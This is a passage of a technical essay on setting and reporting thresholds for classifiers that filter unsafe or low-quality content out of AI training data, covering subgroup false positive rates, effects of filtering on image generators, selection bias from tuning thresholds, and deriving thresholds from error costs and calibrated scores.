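One was a classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B, apparently the same one Stability AI used. At a threshold of 0.7, it flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people, but 7.5% of the pictures of people in a web collection. Its false positive rate there was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. If the two figures cover the same pictures, it flagged about 19% of the pictures of women and 1% of the pictures of men. Stability AI's threshold of 0.1 would have flagged all the same pictures and probably more. Most of the women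 were doing ordinary things, such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera.

An overall error rate can hide a gap of this size. Suppose that 90% of the acceptable pictures in a dataset contain no people and the rest are split evenly between women and men. With the rates above, the overall false positive rate would be only about 1%, even though the filter would discard nearly a fifth of the acceptable pictures of women.

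Calibrating the scores would not necessarily close the gap. If swimwear pictures of women in a dataset are more often explicit than those of men, a calibrated classifier might give an ambiguous picture a score of 0.15 if it shows a woman and 0.05 if it shows a man. Both scores could be accurate, but a threshold of 0.1 would discard only the picture of the woman.

Error rates also vary by subject and depend on what counts as an error. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes. They considered all the works acceptable, so they counted every flag as a false positive. The classifiers flagged 7% to 36% of the works from WikiArt, an online collection, and 22% to 48% of 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored. A developer who wanted a model that could not draw nudity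 at all would consider these flags correct.

Two of the three classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones, while the third flagged both at nearly the same rate. The classifier with the fewest false positives also missed 28% of a set of pornographic images. Riccio and colleagues note that it was more permissive towards nudity in general rather than better at recognising art. A subgroup's false positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports recall.

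### Who passes a CLIP filter

Quality filters can have uneven effects too. In *Who's in and who's out*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited the CLIP filter from *DataComp*, which resembles LAION's. They applied it to the 12.8 million image-text pairs in the small version of the benchmark and kept the 30% with the highest similarity scores.

This single cutoff kept 48% of the pairs with English text, which implies that it kept only about 20% of the rest. That is unsurprising, because CLIP was trained on English captions. The filter also removed captions with LGBTQ+ keywords more often than captions with other identity terms, and it favoured Western websites. Hong and colleagues review earlier audits of text filters, which found similar patterns.

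To compare results by gender, Hong and colleagues used face-recognition software on about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. About 29% of the faces labelled male passed the filter, compared with 25% of those labelled female. The original data had 42% more men than women, and the filtered data had 64% more. They call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented. The change looks smaller as a share of all the faces, with men going from about 59% to 62%.

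The filter sometimes favoured a smaller group. Pictures that a second method associated with Black people passed more often than the far more numerous pictures it associated with white people.

These results measure differences in pass rates, not error rates. The filter is supposed to discard pictures with poor captions, and some websites have worse captions than others. The software may also have guessed people's gender wrongly. To find the error rates, people would have to judge how well the captions fit the pictures within each group.

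### What strict filtering buys

Despite these costs, a strict filter does make image generators somewhat harder to misuse. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million synthetic images, of which a classifier had flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. They removed the flagged images to make the 0% dataset and repeated them to reach higher shares. Each model then generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them chosen to elicit unsafe content. The table also shows the results after they fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive, safe images.

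| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures generated | After fine-tuning on safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

About 1% of the pictures generated from the 1,000 ordinary prompts were unsafe, whatever data the model was trained on. Filtering therefore mattered only for prompts that were meant or likely to produce unsafe pictures.

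The numbers are a good reason to set a strict threshold, because removing the last unsafe images has the most effect. Reducing the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered the rate by only 0.9 points, while reducing it from 1.2% to zero lowered the rate by 4 points. A lenient filter on a heavily contaminated dataset could remove half of the unsafe images and barely lower the rate.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 20.6% in the full dataset and 26.2% in a dataset of one million. A filter that discards many harmless images could therefore lose some of its benefit, because any unsafe images it missed would make up a larger share of the remaining data.

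#### Why some unsafe output remains

The model trained on the 0% dataset still produced many unsafe pictures, possibly because the filter had missed some unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This took out another 14.7% of the images but lowered the rate of unsafe pictures only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because the average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% when they trained the original 0% model with five different random seeds.

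A model trained on filtered photographs also had a rate of 23.1%, so synthetic images were not the cause either. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. A model that can draw people, knives and red liquid can presumably draw a stabbing. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%, a larger reduction than the strictest filter achieved.

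The size of this remainder is uncertain because it depends on the classifier used to measure it. The unsafe rate of the same 0% model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across four classifiers, although with all four, more contamination led to worse results.

#### What later training does

Fine-tuning undid much of the benefit. The fine-tuning set had only about 3,350 pictures, and all four classifiers labelled every one safe, but the 0% model's unsafe rate still rose by 8.7 points. Its advantage over the model trained on the original data shrank from 4 points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the models became more capable and realistic, which made their unsafe pictures easier to recognise as unsafe.

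This weakens the case for filtering strictly first and adding harmless material later. OpenAI and Mostaque were probably right that adding material is easier than removing it, but adding it can also make a model less safe. A developer who plans to fine-tune should compare thresholds both before and after fine-tuning.

#### Are the costs really zero?

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering. This is compatible with OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 2, because the main filter Friedrich's team used removed only 1.2% of the images, and their quality scores are averages over many pictures. Those scores would probably not have changed if fewer of the executives pictured were women.

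The results support treating categories differently. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4 points between the 0% model and the model trained on the original data. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A developer could therefore use a stricter threshold for nudity than for weapons. However, strictness also has its worst side effects for nudity, because nudity filters wrongly discard many pictures of women.

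### Reporting errors by subgroup

A single threshold produces different error rates for different groups and topics because the filter scores their acceptable examples differently. Developers should therefore report false positive rates and recall for the subgroups a filter is likely to affect, as well as overall. These subgroups would include women, young adults and art for a sexual-content filter, and ordinary chemistry and biology for a weapons filter.

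Counting words before and after filtering is an easy way to start. OpenAI's counts took a few minutes and needed no labels. Such counts measure only how much of each topic the filter removed, so someone then has to label samples from the topics with unusually high removal rates. About 450 acceptable examples, drawn at random from one group before filtering, are enough to estimate a false positive rate of around 5% to within two percentage points. Recall is harder to measure, and Leu and colleagues did not attempt it because they had no properly labelled set of explicit images.

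A team that finds a large gap could give each group its own threshold. But the team would need to know which group each example belongs to, and a more lenient threshold for pictures of women would let through more of the sexual images the filter is meant to catch. A better classifier can reduce false positives without that tradeoff. When OpenAI cleaned the training labels for the classifier that checks DALL·E 3's finished pictures, the classifier's false positive rate on one test fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, and it still caught about 87% of the racy images.

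## How often do papers report other thresholds, and what is lost when they do not?

An error rate describes a filter at one threshold, even when the developer breaks it down by subgroup. Readers need results at other thresholds to tell whether a slightly stricter or looser filter would have done better. There seems to be no published count of how often papers on data filtering report these results. The closest studies count how often developers describe their filters at all.

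Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 questions about pretraining. Of these releases, 24 listed the methods used to process the data, 28 gave the purpose of each method, and 20 explained how the developer had implemented each one. All 14 open-source releases explained the implementation, but only six of the 27 that published the model's weights and little else did so. None of the questions was about thresholds. More than 20 releases may have reported one, because a release that fully explained one filter but skipped the others got no credit for explaining its implementation.

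Disclosure does not seem to be improving. Islam and Zaman compared releases with their successors and found that the newer release gained credit on a data-processing question in nine cases and lost credit in 13.

Their questions come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which lists training data among the subjects companies are most opaque about. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had a question about filters for harmful content, but a developer could earn the point with any description of its filter, or by reporting that it did no such filtering.

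Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports for filters meant to reduce harm. For ten of the models they list, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mention no such filter. Most developers did not release the code for their filters, and descriptions of the filters are getting vaguer. By contrast, C4, an older web corpus, was released both filtered and unfiltered, so anyone who doubts its filter can apply another one and compare the results.

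### A small tally

The table compares ten papers and model reports from 2025 and 2026 on five items. In each, researchers used scores to select training text or preference data, either for safety or to match what people prefer. Nine were chosen because they describe a threshold in enough detail to discuss, and the Beam report was chosen as a large developer's account. The tally therefore probably makes reporting look better than it is, and its totals are not estimates for the field. A dash means that no report of the item was found, though the researchers may still have done it.

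| | Threshold stated | Rule for choosing it stated | Several tried | Model retrained at each | Chosen on data separate from the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.939 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 0.0105 | partly | yes, two | yes | – |
| Rathi and Radford | best F1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Glarou and Jaggi | top 5% and top 20% | yes | yes | no | – |
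| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 3 | yes | – | – | – |
| *When Data is the Algorithm* | margin of 0 | yes | yes, two | yes | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.5 | yes | – | – | – |
| Oh and colleagues | 0.10 to 0.90 | – | yes, nine | yes | – |
| Cai and Li | top 80% | – | yes | yes | – |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, safety filter | – | – | – | – | – |

Nine of the ten papers give a threshold, and six trained models at more than one. That is better than the transparency audits would suggest, though the six include both a sweep of nine thresholds and a comparison of only two. The papers are weakest on the last column, where only Rathi and Radford clearly chose their threshold on different data from the data they used to judge the final models.

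Not reporting other thresholds matters less for Liu and colleagues and for *When Data is the Algorithm*, whose filters only check whether the reward model agrees with the label. Researchers can set that threshold without looking at any results.

*Alignment Pretraining* is not in the table because its filter doesn't score documents. The filter flags documents that match a list of patterns, and it flagged 7.88% of the data for the middle stage of training. Such a filter can still be made stricter or looser, for example by requiring one match or two, so a team could report how much data each version removes.

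### What Beam's developers disclose

In November 2026, Reflection published the technical report for its model Beam. The report covers the safety filtering of Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text in a single paragraph. Reflection filtered for sexual content and personal data, but it doesn't name the classifiers or give any thresholds, removal rates or error rates. It says that future filters will look for individual harms separately.

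Those filters will need carefully chosen thresholds. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. That was narrowly the best result among 13 open models and well above the 31% that Reflection gives as a reference score for human experts.

Reflection discloses much more about its quality filters. When it converted scanned documents to text, it dropped those with an average confidence score below 0.8. Its blank-page detector had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%. For English web pages, it kept the top nine of twenty quality tiers, or 45% of the web tokens. The top six had worked best for its largest test models, but it kept more because the final training run would be much longer than any of the tests.

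This is a good account of a threshold because it includes the alternatives, the method of comparison and the reason for going beyond the best tested setting. But outsiders still don't know how often Beam's filters miss pornography, although they know the rate for blank pages. Reflection clearly had the resources to measure its filters and was willing to publish cutoffs, so the missing safety figures need another explanation. Perhaps the safety filter was an off-the-shelf tool that nobody measured.

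### How luck flatters the best threshold

Trying several thresholds and reporting only the best one makes a filter look better than it is. Say a team tries five thresholds that are all equally good, so that each would give a score of 60 if the team could measure it perfectly. Each measured score has a standard error of 0.4 points, which is the typical size of its chance variation. Some of the five will land above 60 and some below, and the team picks the highest. On average:

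best score = true score + *c* × standard error

Here *c* is the average value of the largest of several random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For five draws it is about 1.16, so luck adds 1.16 × 0.4 ≈ 0.47 points. The bonus grows with the number of thresholds, though more and more slowly:

| Thresholds tried | *c* | Points added by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
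| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.75 |

Half a point matters here because the smallest gains from filtering in *When Data is the Algorithm* were about that size. Testing several thresholds also makes false positives more likely. A useless threshold has a 2.5% chance of scoring about two standard errors above its true score, but the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.975<sup>5</sup>, or about 12%.

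The calculation overstates the bonus because it assumes that the five errors are independent. Models tested on the same questions share some of their error, and neighbouring thresholds keep nearly the same data. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the bonus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.47 points to 0.33. The bonus is also smaller if one threshold really is much better than the rest, because the team would usually have picked it anyway.

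To make any of these corrections, a reader needs to know how many thresholds the team tried and how noisy each result was. Papers often don't report the noise either. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), a comparison of filters for Russian-language datasets, acknowledges that the differences it reports come from single runs, with no measure of variance and no significance tests, so readers can't tell whether a small improvement is due to chance.

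A small amount of noise could explain the gain from tuning that Oh and colleagues report. Their method averaged 62.72% before tuning and 63.42% after it, a gain of 0.7 points. If tuning meant choosing among five thresholds that work about equally well, such as those from 0.50 to 0.90, a standard error of 0.6 points in the average would be enough to produce this gain by luck alone. That standard error corresponds to a chance variation of about 1.6 points in each of the seven countries, or two answer pairs in a test set the size of Mexico's. The gain may still be real, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

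### "Optimal" cutoffs in medicine

Medical researchers face the same temptation when they choose the cutoff for a diagnostic test, and statisticians have warned them about "optimal" cutoffs for decades. Researchers can easily demonstrate the problem by drawing many small samples from a large dataset, finding the best cutoff in each, and comparing the results with the whole dataset.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* did this for a common questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. In the full dataset, the best cutoff for flagging possible depression was 8. In samples of 100 people, the apparent best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and the estimates of sensitivity (the medical term for recall) were 6.4 percentage points too high. With 1,000 people, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11 and the overestimate fell to 1.8 points. When the researchers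 fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, the estimates were right on average, even in small samples.

Even 1,000 labelled documents can be too few for choosing a threshold, because recall is measured only on the harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 from the million-document corpus would contain about ten harmful documents, so a threshold tuned on them would depend mostly on which ten were drawn. Adding more harmful documents to the sample reduces this problem but distorts the measured precision.

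*Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, a study of methods for setting medical cutoffs, cites work by Leeflang and colleagues on the same bias and agrees that small samples make it worse. Its calculations assume half the patients have the disease, which it lists as a limitation. That assumption would be even less realistic for web text.

#### A separate validation set

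The standard remedy is to choose the threshold on a validation set and report the result on a separate test set. A threshold that did well on the validation set by chance gets no such advantage on the test set, so the reported score is right on average. This makes each set smaller. Oh and colleagues assigned 85% of the people in their dataset to training and 15% to testing. Splitting the test set in two would have left very few Mexican pairs in each half, so taking the validation set from the training data would have been better.

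A validation set removes only the effect of luck in the test questions. Training is also random, and a lucky run produces a better model, which will also do well on new questions. But another developer who copies the threshold won't get the same luck. A team that wants to recommend a threshold, rather than just release a good model, should therefore train once more at the chosen threshold with a new random seed and report that result. This takes one extra run, no matter how many thresholds the team compared.

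### Is retraining too expensive?

The expense of training a large model at every threshold is a fair reason not to report other thresholds for full-size models like those of O'Brien and colleagues, but a weak one for small preference datasets. Even in pretraining, some teams have trained far more models than a comparison of safety-filter thresholds would need.

The developers of *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web dataset, had to set quality thresholds for languages in which the usual English values might not work. They compared five rules:

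- use the English threshold unchanged
- place the threshold as many standard deviations from the average as it is in English
- remove the same share of the data as the filter removes in English
- remove the most extreme 10% of a reference corpus
- scale the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians

They tested these rules on each group of filters by training models in nine languages, which meant up to 45 models per group. To reduce that number, they skipped any combination that removed more than 75% of the data or none at all. A safety team could also count how much data each threshold removes before training anything, and rule out thresholds that remove too much or nothing.

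Comparing rules for choosing a threshold also helps later users more than comparing the thresholds themselves. Someone with a different classifier can't reuse a threshold of 0.939, but can still pick the threshold that gives the best F<sub>2</sub> on web pages labelled by hand.

A team could compare thresholds with less computation by training one model most of the way, then finishing copies of it on data filtered at different thresholds. In O'Brien and colleagues' setup, the final annealing stage covers an eleventh of the training text, so running that stage at ten thresholds would take less computation than a second full run. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts late, so these partial runs would understate what each threshold can do. They might still show whether the results change gradually or suddenly as the threshold moves.

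Cost does not justify omitting how many thresholds a team considered or why it chose one. Hong and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers who propose a new filter justify its design and evaluate the filter itself.

### Reports that need no large training run

Papers could most simply add the removal rate at several thresholds, preferably by subject. Reflection used this kind of count to find a problem with a popular set of quality rules, without having to train a language model. At their usual thresholds, the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in Reflection's selected web pages on mathematics, code and science, a total of about 1.8 trillion. Reflection then built separate filters for those subjects.

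A team can also report how much two versions of the filtered dataset overlap:

overlap = documents in both versions / documents in either version

The overlap between the documents two filters remove is a much better guide to how far the filters differ than the overlap between the documents they keep, because most documents are nowhere near the threshold and are kept either way. In the million-document corpus, strict threshold A keeps 941,000 documents and lenient threshold B keeps 987,050, including all of A's. The overlap between the kept documents is 95% (941,000 / 987,050), which makes the choice of threshold look unimportant, but the overlap between the removed documents is only 22% (12,950 / 59,000).

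If two filters use the same scorer with different thresholds, readers can work out the overlap in what they remove from the removal rates, because the stricter filter removes everything the lenient one does. Reporting overlap is more useful for comparing two classifiers, or two ways of splitting documents into chunks, because these can remove equal amounts of quite different text.

#### Estimating recall when harmful text is rare

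Removal rates and overlaps don't show how much harmful text gets through. Reflection had a similar problem measuring the recall of its detector for pages on which the text-recognition model got stuck repeating itself. Such pages were so rare that a random sample would have contained too few of them, so Reflection sampled risky pages more heavily and corrected for this by weighting each page by the inverse of its chance of selection.

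The same method would work for a safety filter. If a team labels one in ten of the high-scoring documents and one in a thousand of the rest, each harmful document from the first group counts as ten and each from the second as a thousand. A single labelled sample then gives an estimate of recall at every threshold. The estimate can be imprecise because finding one more harmful document in the low-scoring group adds a thousand to the total, so the team should also report its margin of error.

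#### Specification curves

The threshold is rarely the only arbitrary choice in a filter. A specification curve shows the results under every reasonable combination of choices. Three thresholds, two classifiers and two ways of splitting documents, for example, give 12 combinations. Researchers train a small model on the data each combination produces, plot the 12 results from lowest to highest, and mark under each point which choices produced it. If all 12 models score lower on weapons knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data, the filter works at all three thresholds. If only the four models at the strictest threshold score lower, its success depends on the threshold.

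It is hard to decide which thresholds count as reasonable. *Dichotomization*, a paper on splitting medical measurements into two groups, lists many defensible ways to divide people by body mass index, including at the average, the median, the 75th percentile and the median among people with the disease. For one method, the paper calculates the link between weight and disease at every cutoff across the middle half of the data, in steps of 0.01. A researcher who sees all of those results before choosing a cutoff can easily find a principle that justifies the most attractive one. A team should therefore list its options before it looks at any results, and then plot the results for all of them.

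#### Testing whether the threshold itself is stable

A team that sets its threshold from human labels can also check whether different labellers would have led to a different threshold. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *CleanPatrick* for a benchmark of methods that find faulty images in a dataset. They had 933 medical crowd workers check about 16,600 photographs of skin diseases for off-topic pictures, near-duplicates and wrong diagnoses, then used a statistical model to turn the votes into a probability for each image.

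Three dermatologists judged 400 examples of each problem. Each threshold was then set where the dermatologists began to confirm more problems, rather than at 0.5. The thresholds were 0.76 for off-topic pictures, 0.72 for near-duplicates and 0.77 for wrong diagnoses.

They tested these values with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data already collected. They drew three dermatologists at random from their panel of three, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the thresholds from the majority opinion. They did this 1,000 times. The thresholds for off-topic pictures and near-duplicates stayed the same in every draw. The threshold for wrong diagnoses stayed at 0.77 in only about half of the draws, and its 95% interval ran from 0.51 to 0.77. Across that interval, the number of images counted as wrongly diagnosed ranged from about 5,300 to 6,500.

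The 1,000 repetitions contain less information than they seem to. Whenever the same dermatologist is drawn at least twice, that person's opinion is the majority. This happens in 21 of the 27 possible draws, so the bootstrap mostly recalculates the threshold for one dermatologist at a time. Each of the three decides the result in about 26% of draws, and the full panel decides it in the other 22%. The threshold of 0.77 holds in about half of the draws, as one would expect if the full panel and one dermatologist led to 0.77 while the other two led to something lower. Three experts are too few to determine a threshold when they disagree this much.

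The threshold determines which images count as errors, so changing it can make a method's ranking look better or worse. Gröger and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that the choice hardly affects their benchmark because its main measures depend only on how each method ranks the images. Their other check, which left out each dermatologist in turn, is more convincing. The same method came first each time, although that test included at most 33 wrong diagnoses.

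The bootstrap also kept the same 400 images each time, so it measured disagreement between experts but not the variation due to the choice of images. A team filtering text could resample both the labellers and the documents, without collecting new labels, and publish the resulting range of thresholds. The range would show which thresholds are worth testing in a training run.

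## Can the threshold be derived from the costs of error?

A team can calculate the threshold instead of searching for it if its scores are calibrated and it can say how much worse it is to keep a harmful document than to lose a good one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule for machine learning, and medical researchers use the same rule to decide whom doctors should test or treat.

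### The rule

Suppose a document has a probability *p* of being harmful. Keeping a harmful document is a miss, with a cost of C<sub>FN</sub> (for "false negative"). Discarding an acceptable one is a false removal, with a cost of C<sub>FP</sub> (for "false positive"). The expected cost of keeping the document is *p* × C<sub>FN</sub>, and the expected cost of discarding it is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>FP</sub>. The team should discard it when

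*p* × C<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − *p*) × C<sub>FP</sub>

which is the same as

*p* > C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

If a miss and a false removal are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to estimate the harm of either mistake in dollars.

Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines. For a filter, a convenient baseline is the dataset without the document. Keeping a good document then brings a benefit, keeping a harmful one does damage, and discarding either changes nothing. The cost of wrongly removing a good document is the benefit it would have brought. A team that counted this benefit when the document was kept, and also counted its loss when the document was discarded, would accidentally double the cost.

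A threshold based on the harm each error causes can be far from the one that produces the fewest errors, as a medical example shows. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) considered a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They estimated that death or severe illness follows in 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected ones and 5% of unnecessary operations. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the risk by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold with the fewest errors was 31%, and it caught 88% of the cancers. The lower threshold caught 98% but also sent many more women without cancer for surgery.

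It may be easier to ask how many acceptable documents the team would give up to remove one more harmful one. In the million-document corpus, moving from the lenient threshold B to the strict threshold A discards about 30 acceptable documents for each extra harmful one it removes. A is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 30 times as bad as a false removal. To make this comparison, the team needs error counts from a labelled sample but not calibrated scores.

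### Reading published thresholds backwards

The rule also works in reverse. If a threshold *t* applies to a calibrated score, the cost of a miss relative to a false removal is

(1 − *t*) / *t*

Medical researchers routinely derive thresholds from how bad each kind of error is. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* calculates that a suggested threshold of 7.5% for giving people statins to prevent heart disease implies that a missed case is 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

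The threshold of 0.0105 in O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter would be right if a miss were about 94 times as bad as a false removal. The threshold of 0.5 in their "extra weak" filter would be right if the two errors were equally bad. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939 for weapons text, which would be right if a false removal were about 15 times as bad as a miss.

A team at Anthropic is unlikely to consider losing a chemistry page 15 times as bad as training on weapons instructions. More likely, the score isn't a probability. Chen and colleagues call it a harmfulness score and don't claim that it is calibrated. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim calibration either, and their classifier scores chunks while the filter discards whole documents, so even a calibrated score would not be the probability that a document is harmful. These ratios are therefore not evidence of what either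 team values, because a reader can't infer a team's priorities, even roughly, from a threshold on an uncalibrated score.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting examples into bins by score. Within each bin, they compare the average score with the share of examples that are harmful. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the bins, weighted by the number of examples in each bin.

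For safety classifiers, this error is often large. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers that screen chatbot conversations. Even the best had an average error of 11.4 percentage points, and several were more than 90% confident in most of their answers. These classifiers don't filter training data, but developers build many training filters the same way, by fine-tuning a language model on labelled text.

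A classifier can also be well calibrated on one dataset and badly calibrated on another. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested Jev, a model whose developer advertises calibrated probabilities. Its calibration error was 3 points on one moderation dataset and 29 points on a dataset of scientific papers. For another classifier, Qwen3Guard, the error rose from 9 points on one dataset to 47 on another, although it ranked the examples slightly better on the second. A classifier can therefore rank documents nearly correctly even when its scores are too inaccurate to use as probabilities.

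#### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A team can usually repair the scores with a labelled sample. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to it:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* × score + *b*)</sup>)

The team chooses *a* and *b* so that the curve matches the labels as closely as possible. Changing *a* makes the scores more or less extreme, and changing *b* shifts them all up or down.

A simpler version, temperature scaling, adjusts only how extreme the scores are. It was enough for the classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), where it cut the calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. But it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct a classifier that overestimates harm everywhere.

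The only assumption isotonic regression makes about the shape of the curve is that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose 2% of the documents scored 0.1–0.2 are harmful but only 1% of those scored 0.2–0.3. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and, if they are equally large, gives both a probability of 1.5%. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used this method to calibrate language models' ratings of medical diagnoses against 300 ratings from expert panels.

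This flexibility can lead to overfitting. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of language models as judges, found that isotonic regression memorised its labelled sample when the scores took only a few distinct values. A filter that asks a language model to rate documents from 0 to 5 could easily have the same problem. Platt scaling was the most reliable default in the study.

When acceptability is defined by a rating cutoff, scores should also be calibrated to predict the probability of meeting that cutoff rather than the average rating. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) counted a rating of at least 7 as acceptance. When it calibrated the model's scores to predict people's average rating and then applied the cutoff of 7, the estimated share of acceptable cases was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the scores to predict the probability of a rating of 7 or more reduced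 this error to at most 0.1 points. However, giving every case the same estimate did about as well, so a small overall error doesn't prove that the scores can be used to tell individual cases apart.

#### What calibration cannot do

Calibration doesn't make a classifier better at separating harmful documents from acceptable ones. Platt scaling normally keeps the documents in the same order, and isotonic regression only adds ties, so neither method can help if the scores contain too little information. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the scores from one classifier that writes out its reasoning before it answers were at zero or one. Nearly every threshold between the two would give the same result.

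A team can also skip calibration and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on a labelled sample. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the model at the decision threshold. If the team calibrates the whole scale instead, it can revise the costs later without tuning again.

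The labelled documents need to have scores close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.02, the team needs to know whether documents near it have a 1% or a 4% chance of being harmful, and an average error over ten wide bins hides that difference. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 of these labelled documents, which most teams that can train a language model can afford.

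### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train classifiers on datasets with far more harmful examples than the corpus contains, since a classifier that sees few harmful examples may learn little about them. The scores are then too high for the corpus, but Elkan gives a formula for correcting them. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*):

corrected odds = score odds × (corpus odds / training odds)

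If half of the training examples were harmful but only 1% of the corpus is, the training odds are 1 and the corpus odds are 1/99. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so its corrected odds are 1/99 and the real probability of harm is 1%. That probability is about 8% at a score of 0.9 and 50% at a score of 0.99. A team that keeps the default threshold of 0.5 with this classifier is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false removal, probably without knowing it.

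This correction can reverse which error a published threshold implies is more costly. Chen and colleagues don't give the balance of their training data or the base rate of their corpus. If those were 50% and 1%, a score of 0.939 would correspond to a probability of about 13%, and the threshold would imply that a miss is six times as costly as a false removal, rather than one fifteenth as costly. For O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, 34% of the training documents were proxies for dangerous knowledge. If the classifier was calibrated on that mixture, and 10% of the documents that reached it were proxies, a score of 0.0105 would correspond to a probability of 0.2%. The threshold would imply that a miss is about 440 times as costly as a false removal, rather than 94 times.

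The formula assumes that the labelled examples and the corpus differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless documents, and that each kind looks the same in both. That often isn't true of a web corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 web documents that a language model had labelled. Adding such documents makes the assumption more plausible, but labelling a sample of the corpus itself is a better check.

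The base-rate correction is also easy to apply twice. *Threshold selection*, a page in the documentation for the software package eval_toolkit, gives a cost formula that includes the base rate. The formula is right for scores calibrated on balanced data, but the page presents it for true probabilities, which already account for the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and a miss 50 times as bad as a false removal, the formula gives a threshold of 0.66 instead of 0.02. For true probabilities, 0.66 would be the right threshold only if a false removal were about twice as bad as a miss.

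### What F1 and Youden's J assume about costs

Every statistical measure used to choose a threshold contains a judgement about the costs of error. Accuracy, for example, treats all errors as equally bad. It was still the most common measure for classifiers at two of the three 2024 conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed with the help of a language model.

The judgement inside F1 is harder to see. F1 can be written as

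F1 = 2 × harmful documents removed / (all harmful documents + all documents removed)

Discarding one more document, with probability *p* of being harmful, adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* exceeds the current F1. The filter should therefore keep discarding until *p* falls to half of F1, so the best threshold for calibrated scores is half of the best achievable F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* and noted that the threshold can never exceed 0.5.

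The implied cost of a miss, relative to a false removal, is then 2 / F1 − 1, so it depends on how good the classifier is. The best token classifier that Rathi and Radford trained had an F1 of 0.856. If no other threshold would have given it a higher F1, and its scores were calibrated, the threshold would be 0.43 and a miss would count only 1.3 times as much as a false removal. That ratio may be sensible for medical text, but it would be an odd choice for text about weapons, which the medical text stood in for.

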